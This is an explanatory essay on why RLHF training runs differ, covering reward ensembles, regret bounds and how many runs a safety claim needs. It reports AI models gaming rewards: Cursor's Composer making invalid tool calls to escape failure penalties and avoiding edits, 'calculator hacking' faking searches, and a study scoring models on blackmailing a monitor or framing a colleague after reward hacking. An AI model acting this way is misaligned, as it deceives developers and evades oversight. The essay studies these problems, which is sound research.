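OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words from its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but Nerdy had produced two thirds of them, so the fall doesn't show that the underlying model had changed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction telling the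 model not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

The evidence for the cause is stronger here than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI measured the bias in a specific reward and found the tic in the later training data. But it did not report training a model without that reward, or one without the reused responses, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Sudden switch, slow accumulation or transfer?

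Goblin metaphors increased over several models, which looks more like a small bias that accumulated than an abrupt switch. If responses with and without a goblin metaphor had almost equal rewards, a small bonus could have caused such a switch by making the optimal policy always use the metaphor.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this accumulation with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

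change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance over the model's responses before the update. The trait spreads if responses that show it gain probability, whatever the reason for the gain. Suppose 1 percent of responses mention goblins and each update makes those responses 2 percent more likely. One update raises the rate only to 1.02 percent, but 100 such updates raise it to about 7 percent. Independent random errors would largely cancel over the same period.

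The equation accounts for past changes but does not predict future ones. It also doesn't require the reward to favour the trait itself, as an experiment by Soubki and colleagues demonstrates. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with three seeds per condition, and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the conditions differed in how often the hint was right. In a separate test, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, but wrong hints had almost no influence on models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time.

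The reward was accurate in every condition, so the training prompts alone determined whether the model became sycophantic. This is another reason not to blame GPT-4o's sycophancy entirely on the thumbs-up signal, because the same update also changed the training data.

A habit rewarded under one prompt can also appear under others, which neither a near-tie nor accumulation explains. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this transfer in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by fine-tuning small models on responses that always mentioned goblins. They trained some models with no system prompt, some with a persona prompt, and some first with no system prompt and then with a persona prompt. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins, averaged over three personas.

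| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona prompt had almost no effect under other prompts unless the model already had the habit, in which case it raised mentions under those prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. In a separate comparison that used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the persona prompt, the habit also stayed mostly confined to that prompt.

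These results suggest that the Nerdy reward alone might not have spread goblins so widely, and that reused responses may have helped by training the model to mention them under other prompts. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples instead of a reward, and every example contained a goblin.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B trained with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 39.4 percent of responses under other prompts. Adding a KL penalty for changing the model's behaviour without a system prompt cut this to 4.5 percent, while goblin mentions stayed common under the training prompt.

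### Other accounts from 2026

The closest parallel from another developer comes from Cursor, a coding tool with its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) notes that the resulting failures affected real users, not just simulated tasks.

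Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so an invalid call on a difficult task avoided the penalty for failing. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so Cursor started counting them as failures. The reward also penalised bad edits but did not penalise Composer for making no edit. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

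The second case is stronger evidence about cause than either of OpenAI's, because Jackson and colleagues report that changing the reward stabilised the behaviour. But these were not small changes. Avoiding the whole penalty for a failed task could greatly increase the model's reward, and the problem was an omission in the reward that the model gradually learned to exploit.

OpenAI has also reported a behavior it calls "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. An OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1 and still occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. Later models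 could have inherited it or learned it separately.

A reward error can also go unnoticed for several releases. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the models' written reasoning to Anthropic's reward function and affected three Claude models. The error changed what the reward could respond to, but this doesn't establish how it affected the models' behaviour.

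Other changes in behaviour have nothing to do with the reward. In April 2026 Anthropic traced changes in Claude's behaviour to a software bug and a revised system prompt. Anthropic later searched its training for the origin of biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing a task. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training continued, and it could not identify a single root cause.

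## Do reward-model ensembles make the outcome stable?

A reward ensemble is several reward models whose scores developers combine into one training reward. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models, so retraining the whole ensemble changes the reward less than retraining a single reward model. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all the models share or remove the randomness in policy training. Most experiments have tested whether ensembles raise the average score or reduce overoptimisation, not whether repeated training runs produce models that behave alike.

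### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to rₖ, the training reward can be

- the mean, r̄ = (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², where λ sets how much disagreement counts.

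Suppose five reward models score response A at 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and response B at 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0. Four of the five score B higher, but the last one greatly overrates A.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.80 | A |
| Minimum | 2.00 | 2.60 | B |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.60 | 2.80 | B |

When the scores are averaged, one large error outweighs four small preferences. Taking the minimum discards the high score, and the variance rule ranks B higher whenever λ is above about 0.05.

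The minimum and the variance make sense only if the reward models' scores have a common zero point, which preference data do not provide. If we subtract 5 from both of the fifth model's scores, its preference between A and B stays the same. But all five models now score A at 2, while B's lowest score is −2, so both cautious rules switch to A. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this problem with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

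The rules also differ in how much they depend on any one model. If developers retrain one of the five and its scores change by up to ε, the mean changes by at most ε/5, but the minimum can change by the full ε. The minimum protects against an overrated response but is less stable than the mean.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose each reward model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The sum of k errors then contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

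σ²( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ).

| Reward models | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 5 | 0.36σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.92σ² |
| 20 | 0.24σ² | 0.53σ² | 0.91σ² |
| No limit | 0.20σ² | 0.50σ² | 0.90σ² |

Averaging five reward models removes almost two thirds of the variance if their errors are mostly independent, but only 8 percent if their errors are nearly the same. Adding more models can't bring the variance below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single model's error and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors.

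This formula describes how wrong the ensemble is, not how much it would change if developers trained it again. The shared part of the error, ρσ², may come from the preference data or the base model. If so, a second ensemble trained with the same data and base model will repeat it, and only the remaining error will differ. The difference between the two ensembles' scores then has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ²/k, compared with 2(1 − ρ)σ² for two single reward models. For an ensemble of five, this is one fifth of the variance, whatever the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the ensemble is nearly as wrong as a single model, but it repeats most of its error each time it is retrained. New annotators or a new base model can also change the shared error, and averaging does not reduce that change.

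As an ensemble grows, reversed preferences decline more slowly than the variance does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retrained reward models can disagree on around 17 percent of the response pairs for a prompt. If the reward gaps and errors follow normal distributions, two ensembles of five such models would still disagree on about 8 percent of pairs, and two ensembles of 20 on about 4 percent.

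### Experiments on overoptimisation

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds, which changed the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer. Most of their reward models had 44 million parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judges to label the preference pairs and evaluate the results. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

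They first used the ensembles to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. All three rules beat single reward models, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to 75 percent with flipped labels. With flipped labels, however, the mean still led to overoptimisation as the number of responses grew, while the other two rules did not.

They then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to eliminate overoptimisation, and performance suffered.

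The team also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed about the policy's responses. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20 percent under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models overrated. Those are the responses a new ensemble would be most likely to score differently, so penalising disagreement should also make the reward more repeatable. Coste and colleagues did not report a test of this.

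Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They compared ensembles of five reward models pretrained with different seeds to ensembles of five that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected Reddit summary higher than one from the starting policy.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
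|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the ensemble's benefit, as the formula predicts if models with the same pretraining make more similar errors. It also takes more compute, because each member needs its own pretraining run.

In reinforcement learning, single reward models often led to overoptimisation, and so did many ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed. When the members had different pretraining seeds, only ensembles of the smallest reward models led to it. But the model used to judge the results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The team found more overoptimisation when it used a separate language model as the judge, so the first judge probably shared some of the ensembles' errors.

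The choice of rule made little difference in these experiments, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues found a larger advantage for the cautious rules, perhaps because flipped labels caused their reward models to make more separate errors, which those rules guard against.

### Errors that every member shares

If all five reward models overrate responses with lists by 0.5, the mean and the minimum both rise by 0.5 for those responses and the variance stays the same, so none of the three rules can detect the error.

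In Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, three of the five reward models encouraged lists. The policy trained on the mean of all five also came to use lists in about half of its responses. Averaging made the result depend less on the choice of reward model, but the policy still learned the habit that most of the models rewarded.

The overlong Reddit summaries were another shared error. Training on the ensemble doubled their length and the length of the longest passage they shared with the source, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying. In the news task, where the reward measured factual consistency, the policies learned to write shorter summaries that left out numbers. Such summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and every reward model in the ensemble favoured them.

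Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the reward models may all extrapolate the same way. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right, especially late in training.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models scores each response five times. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by combining several reward models into one. They fine-tune each reward model from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings and a different data order, then average their weights.

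Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. But models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay close enough together that the averaged model is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average. This property, called linear mode connectivity, fails when the models are trained from scratch, even with the same initial weights.

Each fine-tuning run memorises mislabelled pairs in its own way. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the models' weights keeps mainly what all the runs learned, whereas averaging their scores preserves much of the memorised error. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with an averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons. Raising the number of averaged models from two to six and then ten delayed the point at which further training made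 the policy worse.

But the method needs a shared pretrained model, which is what limited the weaker ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison. It can average out differences in fine-tuning but not differences between pretraining seeds.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety into one reward model. They make eight copies, called experts, of the feed-forward part of a layer. One expert processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75, while a router picks among the other seven. After training on preferences, they merge the eight experts into one, so the finished reward model scores responses as fast as an ordinary one. An ensemble of four took about four times as long.

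The comparison with ensembles was close. When the router used six experts per token, the resulting policy won 22.0 percent of comparisons against a policy trained on the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6 percent and tied the rest. With four experts per token, it won 11.8 percent and lost 17.1 percent. The score from a larger reward model still declined after its peak, so some overoptimisation remained. Fu and Xue trained the reward models with three seeds to measure their accuracy but mention no repeated policy runs. Differences of about five points could therefore come from chance in policy training.

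### Do repeated runs become more alike?

Coste and colleagues repeated their main PPO comparison with three seeds. They saw so little variation in the average score that they used a single seed for their other PPO experiments. This is mild evidence of stability, but the seeds varied only the policy training, and policies with similar average scores can still behave differently.

Two papers on variance-aware training provide more direct evidence. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) strengthen the KL penalty on responses where the reward models disagree and weaken it where they agree. To test this, they trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews, running the training four times with each of ten reward models. A larger reward model then scored the 40 policies.

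| Policies | Average reward | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.060 |
| Variance-aware training | 0.22 | 0.012 |

Variance-aware training made the runs much more alike but lost about four fifths of the improvement. Banerjee and Gopalan tuned the penalty so that both groups ended up equally far from the starting model in KL divergence, so the variance-aware policies had not simply changed less. With four runs on each of ten reward models, they could have separated the effects of the reward model and the policy run, but the paper reports only the combined variance.

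In the 2025 follow-up, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method in seven settings. This time the two methods' average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but variance-aware training made the variance between runs 2.5 to 9 times lower. For GPT-2, the variance fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies worse than the reference model fell from 29 to 5 percent.

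The 80 ordinary GPT-2 runs all used the same ten-model average as their reward, yet their scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, almost as large as their mean of 0.31. Because the reward was the same in every run, averaging more reward models could not have removed this variation.

The other six settings are harder to interpret. In these, a language model produced a range for each reward and training drew a random value from that range, so part of the variation came from noise the experimenters added. The three settings with Qwen2.5-0.5B also used a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 18,000 times lower than for Mistral-7B. Such a low rate could hardly have changed the policy, so it is unclear why the spread differed between the two methods. Variance-aware training also didn't always help much. In one Mistral setting, 41 percent of the policies did worse than the reference model, compared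 with 48 percent under ordinary training.

#### What the variance-aware penalty does to ties

Banerjee and colleagues state that the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/(βσ²(y)) ), where σ²(y) is the variance of the reward models' scores for response y. This is not quite right, because their derivation divides the whole objective by a variance that differs between responses. Maximising E[r] − β · E[σ² log(π/π₀)], with the condition that the probabilities add up to one, gives

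π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( (r(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1 ),

where c is the number that satisfies the condition.

Suppose two responses have equal rewards and are equally likely under the reference model, but their variances are 1 and 4. The optimal policy then gives the lower-variance response 74 percent of the time, whatever the value of β. With an ordinary KL penalty, it would keep the reference model's equal probabilities. If both variances equal σ², the effective penalty strength is βσ², so the policy responds more sharply to a small reward gap when the reward models agree more closely.

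The variance measures disagreement about a single response's score rather than about which response is better, so it includes shifts that cancel out when two responses are compared. Such shifts made up most of the disagreement on reasoning prompts in the group's RewardBench measurements. The method would therefore restrain the policy about as much on reasoning prompts as on chat prompts, even though the reward models nearly agreed on the reward gaps for reasoning. Using the variance of the gap instead should allow faster learning on reasoning prompts without making the policy less stable on chat.

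### Why near-ties survive a less noisy reward

Averaging reduces the error in the estimated reward gap between two responses, but it doesn't make the true gap larger. If two responses are equally good, a perfect ensemble gives them equal rewards, so something other than the reward determines which one the policy favors. Lochab and colleagues' toy policy had a reward with no error, and different seeds still led it to different correct answers.

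Averaging reward models can create near-ties. Suppose five reward models score response A above response B by 1.0, 0.8, −0.9, −1.0 and 0.2 points. The average gap is only 0.02. Training on the first model alone would push a policy clearly toward A, while training on the fourth would push it clearly toward B. Training on the average gives almost no push either way, so the starting model and chance early in training can determine which response the policy favors. In this case, the ensemble makes the outcome depend less on the reward model's seed but more on the policy's seed.

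The KL penalty determines whether that is an improvement. The table shows the optimal policy's probability of giving A if the reference model is equally likely to give A or B.

| Reward | Gap between A and B | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.00 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| Fourth reward model | −1.00 | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| Average of five | 0.02 | 55% | More than 99.9% |
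| Average of five after retraining | −0.02 | 45% | Less than 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, the ensemble reduces a complete reversal of the optimal policy to a shift of 10 percentage points. At β = 0.001, the policy still reverses completely, even though the reward changes by far less than it would between two single models. An ensemble therefore stabilises the optimal policy only if the error that remains after averaging is small compared with β.

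### Remedies that act on the policy

Developers can also average policies instead of reward models. *Rewarded soups* describes fine-tuning several policies on different rewards and then interpolating their weights. The method was meant to serve people with different preferences, but it could also reduce variance between runs. Suppose one run gives A 98 percent of the time and another gives it 2 percent. If averaging the weights roughly averages the log-odds, the combined policy gives A about half the time. Averaging m independent runs would divide the standard deviation of the log-odds by √m, reducing variation that a reward ensemble can't.

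This is only an approximation, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. Averaging also can't fix the result when every run has failed, and blending a policy's earlier and later weights did not fix the runs from the worst seeds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. One could test stability directly by training two separate groups of policies, averaging each group, and comparing how the two averages behave.

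#### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the training objective instead. If J is the policy's average reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, they maximise

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the second term. This favours policies whose reward would change little if their weights changed slightly. The reasoning is that responses which exploit a reward model's errors often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large drop in score.

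They trained small Qwen models on school math problems, using three random seeds for each method. One reward checked the answer and its format with fixed rules, and the other came from a language model judge that the policy could fool. The table gives the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Regularisation | Fixed rules | Language model judge |
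|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% ± 0.3 | 20.7% ± 3.8 |
| KL penalty | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 24.2% ± 1.7 |
| Gradient | 56.2% ± 1.0 | 41.0% ± 2.8 |

Gradient regularisation gave the highest accuracy under both rewards. It did not give the smallest spread under either, but three seeds are too few to rank the methods by spread.

Ackermann and colleagues also ran their RLHF pipeline three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new starting policy and a new reward model each time. Few studies retrain everything. Gradient regularisation clearly beat the alternatives when the reward model was weak, but a method called reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

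Neither method should make near-ties more stable. For a policy that chooses between two responses using one adjustable number, the gradient is p(1 − p)δ, where p is the probability of the first response and δ is the reward gap. If the two responses tie exactly, the gradient is zero at every p, so the penalty doesn't favour any value of p. If the gap is 0.001, the penalty is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times γ, which is too small to matter at ordinary strengths. Gradient regularisation removes sharp false peaks, which are a different problem. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could steer a policy towards a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

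Reference resets periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues' analysis, i rounds lead to the same optimal policy as one round with a KL penalty of β/i. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore make the optimal policy as sensitive to the reward as one round at β = 0.02.

#### Stating a preference where the reward is silent

Developers can also add a bonus to a learned reward to break ties in favor of a property they prefer, but the bonus has to be larger than the reward model's errors. If the reward gap has normally distributed errors of about 1.5 points, as on Banerjee and colleagues' chat prompts, the bonus needs to be about 2.9 points to break 97.5 percent of true ties correctly. Averaging five models reduces the required bonus to about 1.8 points if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, but only to about 2.8 points if ρ is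 0.9. For properties that software can check exactly, such as length or valid JSON, developers can avoid the problem by ignoring the learned score among acceptable responses and choosing by the check alone.

Giving a property more weight in the reward doesn't guarantee more of it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to write formal models of processes, with a reward that combined several measures of quality. When syntax received 60 percent of the weight, the syntax score fell to 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward, and most outputs broke the syntax rules. The paper suggests that the uneven weights made the reward less informative and destabilised training. A Qwen model responded to the weights partly as intended, but a Llama model didn't at all, so a bonus that settles a tie for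 one model could disrupt the training of another.

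## What can testing one training run guarantee about the next?

Tests of one trained model show how that model behaves, but they are weak evidence about the next model trained the same way. Stronger evidence requires repeating the whole training process, often dozens of times. Neither an accurate reward model nor a strong KL penalty gives a useful guarantee at realistic settings. Current rules in the European Union and California leave developers much of the decision about when to reassess an updated model.

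### A safe model and a safe recipe

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether that model, a fixed set of weights, is safe. Claiming that a training recipe yields safe models is broader, because it covers all the models that could result from the same data, reward and settings. A paper reporting that a training method reduces deception makes this broader kind of claim.

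Testing a model on more prompts strengthens claims about that model, but not about others trained with the same recipe. If a developer samples 1,000 responses from one model and finds none harmful, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the model responds harmfully to fewer than 0.3 percent of similar prompts. A million harmless responses would make that limit much lower, but they would still come from a single training run.

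Testing one model is enough to judge a training recipe only if every run produces almost the same behaviour. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, one recipe gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. If the highest acceptable score were 0.78, that recipe would produce both acceptable and unacceptable models. Judging even a single model may require repeated tests, because scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested one unchanged model several times. Scores from repeated tests varied more for fine-tuned models than for the models before fine-tuning.

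### How many clean runs are enough?

To test a recipe, a developer can treat each training run as one trial that passes or fails. If a fraction f of runs fail, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all passing | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
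| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Bringing the upper limit on the failure rate below 5 percent takes 59 runs if none fail, or 93 if one fails. For the 32-billion-parameter programming model that Zheng and colleagues trained, 59 runs would take about 670,000 GPU-hours.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely before testing, the chance that the next run fails would be 1/(n + 2) after n runs without a failure. That is 14 percent after five runs and 1.6 percent after 59.

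Recording a score for each run, instead of only a pass or a fail, can reduce the number of runs needed. If scores follow a normal distribution and five runs average at least 4.2 standard deviations on the safe side of the threshold, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of runs would pass. But this calculation can badly underestimate the risk if most runs score similarly and a few collapse.

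The limits in the table also assume that the test catches every bad model. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the limit on the failure rate after 59 clean runs rises from 5 percent to 6.2 percent. And the runs must repeat every part of the recipe that the claim covers, so 59 clean runs on one reward model give a limit for that reward model only.

### Measuring misalignment run by run

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) used the training run as the unit of analysis. The study examined reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can become misaligned in other ways too. Jose and Stastny asked whether first training a model on documents that describe such cheating as acceptable could prevent this wider misalignment.

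They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents, some of which argued that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using prompts that hinted at ways to cheat. For comparison, they gave the original model the same reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on the documents. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, such as whether the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system or framed a colleague for breaking the law.

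| Training | Runs | Range of misalignment scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents appear to have made the problem worse. Jose and Stastny checked this with a permutation test, which compares the observed result with every other way of dividing the scores between the groups. Nine scores can form groups of four and five in 126 ways. The observed division had the largest difference in averages, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest p-value possible with this number of runs, however large the effect. When they left out the blackmail measure, on which the document-trained model already scored badly before reinforcement learning, p rose to 0.016.

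Three runs per group would not have been enough for a permutation test to reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Six scores can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the groups gives a difference of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

The error bars in the study's main chart use evaluation samples pooled across runs. Jose and Stastny warn that this can understate the variation between runs, so they also report every run separately. With only one run per condition, the documents could have seemed to raise the score by anything from 0.01 to 0.30, depending on the runs.

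The p-value supports a difference between the two recipes, but it doesn't limit how misaligned the next model could be. The document-trained runs also seem to have all started from the same document-trained model. If so, the spread from 0.37 to 0.55 leaves out any variation from repeating the document training.

### Can an accurate reward model replace repeated runs?

It would be much cheaper to test the reward model once and conclude that any policy trained on it will be good. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when this conclusion is valid. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret:

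regret = (best average true reward − policy's average true reward) / (best average true reward − worst average true reward).

Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. A developer chooses the highest acceptable regret, L, and a limit on the reward model's average error over the responses in its training distribution. Fluri and colleagues call the distribution safe if every policy that is optimal under a reward model within the error limit has regret below L. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low average error but whose optimal policy has high regret.

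If the training distribution gives every possible response some probability, a strict enough error limit always makes it safe. A single prompt shows how strict the limit must be. Let the true rewards run from 0 to 1. For an optimal policy to choose a response that is worse than the best one by L, the reward model's errors on those two responses must add up to at least L. These errors raise the average least if they fall on the rarer response. If the rarest response has probability p in the training distribution, safety therefore requires

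average error < L × p.

Fluri and colleagues prove a general bound of the same form, with extra factors for multi-step tasks. If L is 0.5 and the rarest response appears once in a million samples, the average error must be below 0.0000005. Individual language model responses are far rarer. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

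With a realistic error limit, one overrated response is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose the true reward is 1 for refusing a dangerous request and 0 for helping with it. Emoji answers make up one in 100,000 training responses. The reward model gives them 1.1 and scores everything else correctly, so its average error is 0.000011. Yet without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes its reward always gives the harmful emoji answer and has a regret of 1.

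Adding emoji answers to the training data would fix this example, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. If the error limit is 0.001 and there are at least 1,000 harmful styles with no responses in common, no training distribution is safe. The styles' shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one style makes up no more than a thousandth of it.

#### What the KL penalty changes

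With a KL penalty, the reward model must overrate a rare response by more before the policy adopts it. Suppose a bad response has a true reward of 0, all other responses have a reward of 1, and the reward model's training data come from the reference model. The table shows the error needed for the optimal policy to give the bad response 90 percent of the time at β = 0.1. Without a penalty, any error above 1 is enough.

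| Bad response's probability under the reference model | Error needed on that response | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.68 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.14 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in a million | 2.60 | 0.000003 |

When a bad response is rarer under the reference model, a larger reward error is needed to make the trained policy favour it. The error needed grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average shrinks in proportion to the response's probability. A reward model can therefore have low average error and still lead to high regret, even with the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF, where they measure the reward model's error by how well it predicts choices between pairs of responses. Low error still permits high regret if, for every prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad response. They expect real language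 models to meet this condition. With a penalty, a sufficiently accurate reward model can guarantee that the trained policy has less regret than the reference model, unless the reference model was already optimal for the penalised objective.

Limiting the reward model's scores would strengthen the protection. If every score must lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of a response by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a response with a one-in-a-million chance before training has at most about a 2 percent chance afterward. At β = 0.02 the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for the limit to help.

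The theorem is a worst-case result: a distribution is unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit is bad, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they consider their result weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, whereas a real training run may never sample a one-in-a-million response. But when overrated responses are more common, policies do learn to produce them, as in the experiments with "Certainly" and "python". A bad policy is therefore possible even when error on test data is low, though not necessarily likely.

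### What would a guarantee from continuity need?

A developer could instead try to prove that the next policy will behave almost like the one already tested. If no reward-model score changes by more than ε, the KL penalty keeps the total variation distance between the optimal policies below ε/(2β). Guaranteeing that no behaviour's frequency changes by more than 1 percentage point therefore requires ε to be at most 0.02β.

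| β | Largest change allowed in any score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 |

Retrained reward models change far more than this. On Banerjee and colleagues' chat prompts, the gap between two scores typically changed by 1.5 points, which could happen if one score rose by 0.75 and the other fell by 0.75. For ε = 0.75, the guarantee requires β to be at least 37.5. When β is 37.5, a one-point advantage raises the odds of the better response by only 2.7 percent, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the reward.

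The guarantee is more useful for rare harms, because the odds of any behaviour change by at most a factor of exp(2ε/β). If ε is 0.05 and β is 0.1, a harm that occurred in 1 in 10,000 responses can now occur in at most about 2.7 in 10,000. The same values allow the rate of a common behaviour to shift by up to 24 percentage points.

Either guarantee needs a limit on how much the score can change for every response the policy might give, and no finite test set can provide one. Developers could instead build the limit into the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a learned score clipped to between 0 and 0.01. Retraining then cannot change any reward by more than 0.01, and at β = 0.1 no behaviour in the optimal policy can shift by more than 5 percentage points. But the learned preferences then have little influence, because even the largest possible difference in learned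 score changes the odds between two correct answers by only about 11 percent.

These calculations also assume that both runs use the same reference model and reach the optimal policy, which real training often fails to do.

### Do current rules allow one assessment to cover another model?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show they comply. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a few developers.

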